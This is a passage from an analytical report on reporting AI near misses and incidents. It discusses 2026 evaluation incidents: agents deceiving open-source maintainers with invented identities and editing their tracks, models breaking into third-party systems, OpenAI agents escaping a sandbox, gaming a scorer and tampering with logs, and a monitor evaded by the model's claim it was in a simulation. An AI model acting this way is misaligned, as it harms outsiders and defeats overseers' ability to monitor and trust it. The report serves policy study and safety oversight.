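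Something similar may have happened at Reagan National. A manager testified that controllers dealt with tightly spaced traffic by "making it work", and the NTSB found that this attitude had become routine. Every busy evening that ended safely could look like proof that controllers could cope.

Outcome bias also affects how people judge the FAA now. The 15,214 encounters look damning because the reader knows about the collision. Beforehand, a reasonable analyst might have compared airports by how often the collision-avoidance equipment in airliners told pilots to climb or descend. Reagan National had 13.9 such warnings per 10,000 flights, below the national average of 21.7. But the equipment doesn't give those instructions below about 900 feet, so this measure excluded the airspace where the aircraft collided. And the controllers' working group had already asked for the route to be moved before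 the collision, so its request can't be attributed to hindsight.

### Near-miss reporting for AI

AI has nothing comparable to ASRS. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, although other high-risk industries routinely track them to detect problems. They also cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. People usually complain when something has gone wrong for them, and they have no reason to complain about a deletion that a permission check stopped. A company that relies on complaints will therefore overlook most of its near misses.

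Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries and suggest that governments and industry bodies consider letting employees, users and outsiders report AI near misses. They argue that a system designed for learning usually can't also hold companies to account, because people don't volunteer reports that might lead to a fine, so pursuing both aims may require separate systems. They say researchers agree that people who report their own near misses should not be punished for it.

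In one respect, near misses may be more informative for AI than for aviation. A pilot who misreads an instruction may just be tired, and the next pilot may read it correctly. But copies of a model share its flaws, and thousands of them may be working at once.

A reporting system would also need a definition of "too close". Wei and Heim warn that a low threshold can swamp a system with useless reports. An agent may run into permission checks many times a day for innocent reasons, much as airliners and helicopters often passed within a nautical mile of each other. INES's questions about defence in depth would help to separate out the serious cases. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer database, but a permission check blocks the command, and there is a recent backup. Another agent sends the same command with no permission check and no backup, and the database survives only because the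 network connection drops. Neither attempt does any damage, but the second deserves a much higher rating because the database had no layers of protection, while in the first case it had two.

But both agents sent the same command, so a report should record the attempt separately from the state of the safeguards. Aviation needs this distinction less because hardly any pilots try to get round the safeguards.

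The FAA waives penalties for people who report to ASRS only if their violation was accidental, and the INES manual excludes malicious acts. Many of the AI cases involve an agent that knowingly went beyond its instructions, so a direct copy of either system might leave out the most important ones. One solution would be to base immunity on the developer's conduct instead of the model's. If an agent deliberately broke into a server but the developer didn't intend it to, the developer's mistake would be closer to a pilot's accidental violation.

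ASRS also depends on reports from the people who made the mistake. A pilot knows what confused her, has her own life at stake and gets protection from licence suspension in return for reporting. An AI agent usually doesn't report itself, and that protection would give it no reason to. A developer can try to create a similar incentive through training. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model to write a confession after its answer and rewarded the confession only for honesty, so that admitting to a broken rule didn't lower the model's score for the answer. This resembles the reasoning behind ASRS, but a confession is useful only if the model can identify what it did and describes it truthfully.

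For now, most evidence of AI near misses will have to come from logs, which are more like the FAA's radar data than like pilots' reports. Radar data doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, but somebody has to look at it. The developer holds the logs and can decide not to search them, or not to tell anyone what it finds.

Developers have good reasons to keep quiet about near misses. A published near miss can embarrass a company, help its competitors, draw the attention of regulators such as the FTC, or end up in a lawsuit like the nonprofits'. Even an industry with less at stake may not cooperate. NASA runs a version of ASRS for American railways, and Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies had joined it by 2022. They expect AI companies to be hard to recruit too, partly because competition discourages them from sharing technical details.

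Confidentiality would also be harder to guarantee. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among many thousands, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models. A detailed account of how an agent got past a particular safeguard might identify its developer even with the name removed, and without those details, other developers could learn too little from it.

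## The UK AI Security Institute's test agents, July 2026

On 4 August 2026, AISI published an account of a near miss in its own work. During a routine test of hacking ability, AI agents acted against real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The most serious attempts failed and AISI found no real-world harm, but it treated the episode as a serious incident.

### What the agents did

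The agents were trying to solve a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player must find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI was comparing a new version of the exercise with an existing one, and ran them 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test, and AISI counted 19 such actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
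| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of 43 runs is 21%, but this is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

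In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It seems to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in Willison (2026). The agent invented several people to persuade the project's maintainers to accept the code. When Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, warned a maintainer about the code, the agent used one of its false identities to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

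AISI's security staff noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when a general network monitor flagged unusual traffic. They stopped every run within an hour.

### Why AISI called it serious

"No real-world harm" is slightly too generous. AISI acknowledged that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. For example, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. The maintainers and Demir also lost some time. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), goes further and counts the deception itself as a harm, much as Spena does with any infringement of a right.

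AISI instead assessed each action for its potential to cause real-world harm, which is expected-harm reasoning without numerical estimates. Malicious code in a public project, for example, can reach everyone who installs it. AISI added that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow because it depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

It is hard to say how close the agent came to succeeding. Suppose a typical maintainer would refuse such code 99 times in 100. Then the agent was not close to succeeding with this project, but an agent that tried 100 similar projects would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The potential harm therefore depends on how many attempts agents make, as well as on how carefully each maintainer reads the code.

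AISI also gave reasons that don't depend on the size of the possible damage. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. It wrote that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention". Novelty is a good reason to investigate, but an agent that had done the same thing many times before would be just as much at fault. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) still described the incident as serious while repeating that it had caused no real-world harm.

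Demir had dealt with the agent before AISI made anything public, and GitHub, the hosting platform, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. This outside evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off powerful new tools, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

### The safeguards and the evaluator

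To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, so those filters didn't fail. The isolation between the agents and AISI's other systems held, although no agent tried to break it. But nothing separated the agents from the rest of the internet, and the exercise had no live monitoring.

Most of the safeguards that worked came from people AISI had not asked to help contain its test: a maintainer who habitually reviewed code, a student who became suspicious, and a stranger who took the precaution of opening the file in isolation. On the harm-based view, this matters only because such people are unreliable safeguards. On the rights-based view, it also matters that the test used their time and attention for a purpose they had not chosen, which would be a problem even if they were perfectly reliable.

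AISI admitted that it had set up some of the tasks wrongly and had been too slow to reconsider the risk of giving the agents internet access as models improved. It had allowed that access so that the agents could download tools, and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew of a suitable precaution. These mistakes look like a failure of care whether or not anyone got hurt.

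In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt the exercise with simulated targets, and Mythos 5 frequently attacked those too. This weakens the defence that permissive testing uncovers behaviour a safer test would miss. AISI could apparently have learned much of what the incident showed without exposing anybody to risk, though it may not have known beforehand what to simulate.

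Anthropic, the developer, also played a part. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries and one without. Employees found the version without the exercises much more usable, and Anthropic released it. That version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. In September, Anthropic wrote that removing the exercises had been a mistake and had probably made the model less well aligned. Judging the decision by what happened in July would be outcome bias, but the slightly worse scores were available before the release.

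### Anthropic's three intrusions

Five days before AISI's report, Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own. It began looking for them after OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real organisations' systems without permission. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environment. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

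The six runs made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of data.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
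- An internal research model lost contact with its target, went looking for another and broke into an unrelated company. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is far below the rate in AISI's test. But the two figures aren't comparable, because AISI gave every agent internet access, while most of Anthropic's agents probably never had the chance to attack anyone real.

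Anthropic's intrusions did more damage than the AISI incident. Anthropic later reported that one Opus 4.7 run had deleted a user's account. But it found no sign that these models had tried to hide what they were doing, whereas the agent in AISI's test lied to people and covered its tracks. The AISI incident would therefore rank below Anthropic's by actual damage but above them by deception. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty in the AISI case.

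Anthropic changed its mind about what had gone wrong in its own tests. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model through a test). By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both its security and the models. In September it said it should not have drawn such strong claims about the models' beliefs from what they had written.

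Neither AISI nor Anthropic is a neutral judge, since AISI designed the test that went wrong and Anthropic built the model. AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate Anthropic's own incidents, initially for eight weeks, and allowed its employees to share confidential information with METR. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that METR's researchers were getting the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its staff.

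### Whether the test conditions excuse the model

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks in AISI's test "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and no filters. That is a fair criticism of AISI. But while these conditions explain why nothing stopped the agent, they gave it no reason to think its conduct was acceptable, just as an unlocked door doesn't give a burglar permission to enter. AISI had switched off the filters around the models, but the models still had the training that was supposed to make them behave well without filters.

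AISI had also not told the agents to stay off particular websites or to avoid deceiving people. It said that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary. The lack of a prohibition would be a better excuse if only AISI had been affected. An agent that deletes an old file on its user's computer may reasonably guess that the user won't mind. But AISI had no right to let an agent deceive the maintainers of someone else's project, so the lack of a prohibition did not amount to permission.

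Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run from its own incident, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. This suggests that an explicit rule might have prevented some of the misconduct at AISI, but could easily have lost its effect in a run lasting many hours.

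The misconfigured tasks are a stronger excuse. In some of AISI's runs, the instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the permitted scope. Anthropic's incidents suggest that this kind of pressure matters. When researchers replayed the internal research model's run with a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 first tried to quit when its task became impossible, but the quit command didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and broke into a third party's system.

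But in some of AISI's runs, the agent went outside the scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the exercise properly, so an impossible task can't be the whole explanation. Ten runs, some of which influenced one another, are too few to show how much of the behaviour an impossible task explains.

The most important excuse is that the agent may not have known its targets were real. Lying to a maintainer who exists only in an exercise is more like bluffing at poker than committing fraud. AISI described its early evidence on this as mixed. Järviniemi and colleagues later found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, but gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

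Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by experimenting on its own incident, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model the information it had received at each step, one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of these pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged evidence that it was dealing with real systems in about 1% of its steps.

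The researchers also replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. It abandoned that route completely only when told outright that the system was on the public internet. If the model had found the attack acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

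In another replay, a researcher asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When the researcher asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. It had apparently adjusted its estimate to suit its plan, when it should have changed the plan. Even the lower figure would hardly justify going ahead. If publishing the package would do $500,000 of damage in the real world, a 2% chance of that has an expected cost of $10,000, and the only benefit was solving an exercise.

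These experiments are limited because editing a transcript doesn't recreate the original situation, and the model may continue misbehaving partly because the earlier steps already show it doing so. Anthropic also relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. Separately, it built new simulations of this kind of exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of these runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly believed that something about the situation was fake.

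Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. That seems right for models like these. If an agent behaves well only when it believes its surroundings are real, its good behaviour depends on recognising when they are, and the July incidents show that these models do this poorly. A model's claim that it is in a simulation can also undermine safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the model had written in its reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers hid the reasoning, the system flagged about half.

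Opus 4.7 instead recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, evidence that the business was genuine made almost no difference to how often the model engaged with the company's systems (69% without the evidence and 67% with it). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's conduct therefore depended more on whether it thought it had permission than on whether real people were involved. But it almost never checked whether it had permission, and when researchers asked who had authorised it to enter a real company's system, it conceded every time that nobody had.

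The conditions excuse some of the conduct but not all of it, and they matter more for judging blame than for judging whether the model failed. A model that breaks into the wrong company because of a confusing prompt has still done something that neither its developer nor the company wanted. The developer would want to fix both the prompt and the model's readiness to attack on a guess.

The internal research model recognised a real company and stopped. In July, Anthropic took this as a hopeful sign. It then replayed the run from that point, and the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic notes that the model might still have stopped eventually. Even so, anyone who praised its disposition based on the original transcript would have been giving it credit for luck.

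### An intrusion the owner never noticed

The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. The earliest incident was in April.

On the harm-based view, damage counts whether or not the owner notices it. A deleted account is a loss even if nobody has looked for it, and copied credentials create a risk of further loss until someone changes them. The view is harder to apply to an intruder who reads a few files and leaves, especially if the owner eventually hears about it. The models mostly got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. If Anthropic's warning led a company to fix these before a criminal found them, the intrusion may have left the company better off.

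A harm theorist can still condemn the intrusion by judging it on the harm expected when it began. The models had no plan to warn anyone, so the later benefit was luck. But suppose a more careful agent broke into companies, changed nothing and always sent them a helpful report. Its intrusions might be expected to do more good than harm, and a harm theorist would then have to approve of them or appeal to indirect effects, such as the fear the practice would create. On the rights-based view, the agent should have asked the companies first. Security researchers often look for weaknesses with a company's permission, and the company decides which systems they may test.

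The four Opus 4.7 runs all attacked the same company, which raises the same difficulty as Edwards's second doctor. If two of them copied the same records, the company would have lost control of those records even if only one of the two had done so. By the plain counterfactual test, neither run harmed the company, although together they did. The rights-based view avoids this problem because each run entered without permission.

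Unlike Ripstein's napper, these agents took data and in one case deleted some. Their actions also involved people other than the owner. The company database that Opus 4.7 entered held information about users, who had their own interest in who read it and were even less likely than the company to find out.

An intrusion can also be a greater wrong if the owner doesn't notice it. An owner who knows about an intruder can change the passwords, warn her users or take the system offline. If she doesn't know, she loses those choices as well as the choice of whom to let in. On the rights-based view, this is a reason to tell her even if the investigation will cost her more than it saves. A harm theorist who was confident that no further damage would follow might prefer not to tell her, but the company with the most to lose from disclosure would usually be the one making that judgement.

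Owners who don't notice an intrusion depend on the developer to look for it. Anthropic's first search missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January, in which the model read one person's private information. After finding that incident in August, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

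## The Hugging Face breach and the laws on reporting AI incidents

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, unlike the companies that Anthropic's models had entered. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described a break-in by an autonomous AI agent of unknown origin. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. They had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

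Since January, California had required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. But a state official told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". If he was right, that law did not require OpenAI to report it.

### What the agents took

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and put the models in a sandbox without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, though nobody had told them to do either. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day.

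The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform or with the software it distributes. In July it was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. John Lindsay of OpenAI told the August hearing that the company had found no evidence of broad access to that data. The agents also got into four accounts at other services. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal Labs, another technology company, said OpenAI's agent had gained access there.

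The breach harmed Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. But the harm was small compared with what the law requires. Even a $10 million clean-up bill would have been only 1% of the $1 billion in property damage that California treats as catastrophic.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced on 29 September 2025 that he had signed the law, known as SB 53. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official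 analysis of the bill, lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.
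- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so it meets none of the first three thresholds. These thresholds can have strange results. An escaped agent that broke a warehouse worker's finger would meet one of them, but an agent that escaped and destroyed $900 million worth of another company's data would meet none.

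According to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents "that actually result in harm", one of several changes meant to address opposition to the bill.

### Whether the breach fits the fourth category

The official who said the breach did not meet the reporting requirements was Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services. In the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), he does not explain which requirement it failed. His office later told Mission Local (2026) that the law wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The breach plainly fell outside the first three categories, so whether it was reportable depended on the fourth. In July, Arnold and Llerena concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that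 it was unclear whether the breach met all of the fourth category's requirements.

Those requirements apply only to frontier models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that one of the models in the company's own incidents was not a frontier model. The law would not apply if such a model deceived its developer.

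In July it was unclear whether OpenAI's agents had used deceptive techniques. Stealing the answers to a test is cheating, but an agent that does so openly may just be using every means it can find. Better evidence became public on 27 August, more than two weeks after the hearing, from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reported that agents spent days trying to trick the test's automated scorer into accepting their cheating, sometimes by trying to tamper with logs.

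The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and the breach fits this wording awkwardly. The agents subverted OpenAI's controls when they left the sandbox, but they did so by exploiting a software flaw, which needn't deceive anyone. They were arguably deceiving OpenAI when they tried to fool the scorer, but a scorer measures performance and doesn't restrain the agents. A company's lawyer could argue that no single act both deceived the developer and subverted its controls or monitoring. Tampering with logs comes closest to doing both, because developers use logs to monitor what their agents do.

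The agents were taking part in an evaluation, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to elicit hacking within a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena also think the breach arguably falls outside the exclusion. The exclusion makes more sense for tests like Lynch and colleagues' simulated workplaces, where researchers were looking for sabotage and would have had to report their own results without it.

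Arnold and Llerena think materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to meet, because the breach did limited financial harm and was far from an event that kills dozens of people. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it comes from certain kinds of conduct, and the agents did engage in two of them when they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

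But it is unclear from the definition how large an increase in risk must be to count as material. Suppose the breach showed that the yearly chance of an AI agent doing $1 billion of damage was 1 in 1,000, when experts had thought it was 1 in 10,000. The risk would be ten times as high as they had thought, and the expected loss would be $900,000 a year higher, but the chance of a disaster would be less than a tenth of a percentage point higher.

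An incident must meet all these requirements. If three of them were independent and each 70% likely to be met, the chance of meeting all three would be about 34%. Arnold and Llerena also point out that establishing whether a model deceived anyone or whether the risk has gone up often takes an investigation. A report is supposed to provide the information for that investigation, but under SB 53 the developer needs the answers before it knows whether it has to report.

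New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California's law does, according to Arnold and Llerena. An incident that falls outside that definition is therefore excluded in all three states.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for instance because a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested or because important controls failed. This standard fits the breach much better, since it requires neither injury nor deception. But OpenAI could still have argued that the breach revealed a risk without increasing it.

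### Serious incidents in the European Union

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires companies to report "serious incidents". Article 3 defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that are intended to protect fundamental rights
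- serious harm to property or the environment

One of these must have happened, so a failed attack like the one in AISI's test would not normally count. But the item about fundamental rights doesn't require any loss. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so if an AI system led to a patient's medical records being read unlawfully, that could be a serious incident even if the patient was no worse off. This item is closer to the rights-based view than anything in SB 53, but it covers only obligations that protect fundamental rights, and an agent that entered a company's server and read nothing personal might not infringe any of those.

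Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 73 is unlikely to apply to the Hugging Face breach, because a model taking a hacking test inside a laboratory is not a high-risk system on the EU market.

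Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The article sets no deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed in 2025, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If that deadline applied here, OpenAI's report would have been due around 25 July. But the code's deadlines are for serious incidents, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks. OpenAI could argue that a break-in counts only if it leads to one of the four results in Article 3.

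OpenAI might also argue that the Act doesn't apply at all. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of AI models before a company puts them on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests that went wrong. It fits the research prototype well, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The case for GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker, because OpenAI described only the prototype as unreleased. If Sol was already on the EU market, the tests came too late for the exemption to cover it.

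Lawyers on the other side can point out that Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, which suggests that the duties begin before release. They could also note that the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions". That argument is weaker, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its agents inside one. The exemption's purpose may matter more. It lets researchers work on models before outsiders are exposed to them, and outsiders were exposed once the agents broke into another company.

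The European Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models through the AI Office. The Commission can request information from a provider under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It would have to decide how far the research exemption extends before it could use these powers over the Hugging Face breach.

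### Whether companies should report before anyone is harmed

If the law requires a report only after 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, the government will rarely learn anything new from the reports, because an event that large would already be in the news. Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on how much officials and the public could learn about the risks from an incident. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or expose failures of safety and security, which could include harmless incidents.

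Reports could also give early warning. OpenAI's technical report describes several events that preceded the breach and did no obvious damage outside the company. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents getting internet access they weren't allowed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity that staff traced to a hacking evaluation, and those on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, the company discovered that agents had taken control of an internal server. It took the server offline, made some fixes and resumed its hacking evaluations two days later.

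If a law had required a report within 15 days of the first of these events, the state would have had one by about 10 June, a month before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The report might not have prevented the break-in. The FAA had far better data about Reagan National and still left the helicopter route where it was. But writing a report might have made more people at OpenAI take notice. The company says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise at the time how significant it was that the agents were communicating with one another.

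The other main argument is that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer the information. Snow acknowledged at the hearing that the recent incidents had become public through voluntary disclosure. KQED asked how often models had misbehaved at companies that decided not to mention it, a question nobody outside those companies can answer. California requires a hacked company to tell people when hackers have taken certain kinds of personal data, but that law doesn't require a developer to announce that its own model did the hacking.

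Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders may examine. Mission Local reported that METR and Redwood Research had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective the company's safeguards and investigation had been. Their findings about the agents are valuable, but a regulator would also want to know why the hacking evaluation continued after the June alarm.

One objection to reporting incidents before they cause harm is that there could be too many reports, a problem Wei and Heim raised about near misses. Lindsay told the hearing that outside experts were helping OpenAI go through billions of agent actions. To address this, Arnold and Llerena would ask for periodic reports on most events and fast notice only of the most severe. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some of the information.

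Another objection is that the rules would be vague. Researchers see unexpected behaviour all the time, and two careful companies could disagree about which examples matter. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, so companies have reason to want clear rules. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency the power to refine the categories as it learns more. That would help eventually, but companies would have to follow the vague rules first. The existing law is also unclear, since its fourth category is difficult to apply.

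Reporting rules could also penalise companies for being open. A company that tests its models hard and searches its logs will have more to report than one that does neither, and its reports may lead to legal trouble. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported one such investigation in September, after OpenAI had published its account of the breach. If reports lead to subpoenas, companies may decide it is safer not to look for incidents. Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies can't avoid reporting by skipping the tests. They note that under the voluntary system, companies that share information already attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

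These objections are much weaker against a narrower duty to report every unauthorised entry into an outsider's computer systems. Anthropic's first search found only six such runs, so officials could handle the number of reports. An owner's lack of permission is also usually easier to establish than a material increase in catastrophic risk. The breach of a right would trigger this duty, but a harm theorist could support it too, because a harmless break-in is evidence that the same model might commit a damaging one. It would not cover an agent that deceived only its own developer, so the periodic reports would still be needed for those cases.

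### Proposals to change the law

Hugging Face's chief executive called on 3 August for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked California later that month to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections to stop models from getting round a developer's internal security.

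OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face breach without requiring proof of injury, deception or catastrophic risk. Because of the word "could", it might also cover some failed attempts. But it would probably not cover the agents' takeover of a server inside OpenAI in June, since no third party's security was at stake. It also would not cover an agent falsifying its own logs unless the agent's conduct also threatened an outsider. The definition would therefore exclude some of the warnings that came before the breach.

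SB 53 already covers some models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and incident reports must include whether the incident involved internal use. So changing what counts as an incident may matter more than extending the law to unreleased models.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and didn't support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. It made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether there was time to amend the law. By 31 August the legislature had approved a different bill, SB 813 (MLex, *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks*, 2026), which would set up a framework for independent assessments of AI systems' safety risks. On 4 September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree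 a safety pact among themselves (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, still listed the reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to improve. It recommends that the state make sure the government receives enough information about these incidents, and identifies the way officials sort through that information as one of the important choices in putting SB 53 into practice. It also recommends building up the state's capacity to evaluate AI systems, which would help officials understand the reports they receive. Some of its writers and advisers have since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, all of which the proposals would affect.

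Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce evidence about AI's risks that can improve later laws. This is a good reason to pass a modest law early, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition of incidents that mostly requires injury. In the law's first year, OpenAI's agents broke into another company after weeks of warning signs, and the state learned about it from OpenAI's public announcement.

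## How incident databases record events without damage

Several public databases collect AI failures, mostly from news stories and other public disclosures rather than legally required reports. Their editors have made different choices about whether to include events that did no damage, so one database may list an event as an incident while another leaves it out.

### What counts as an incident

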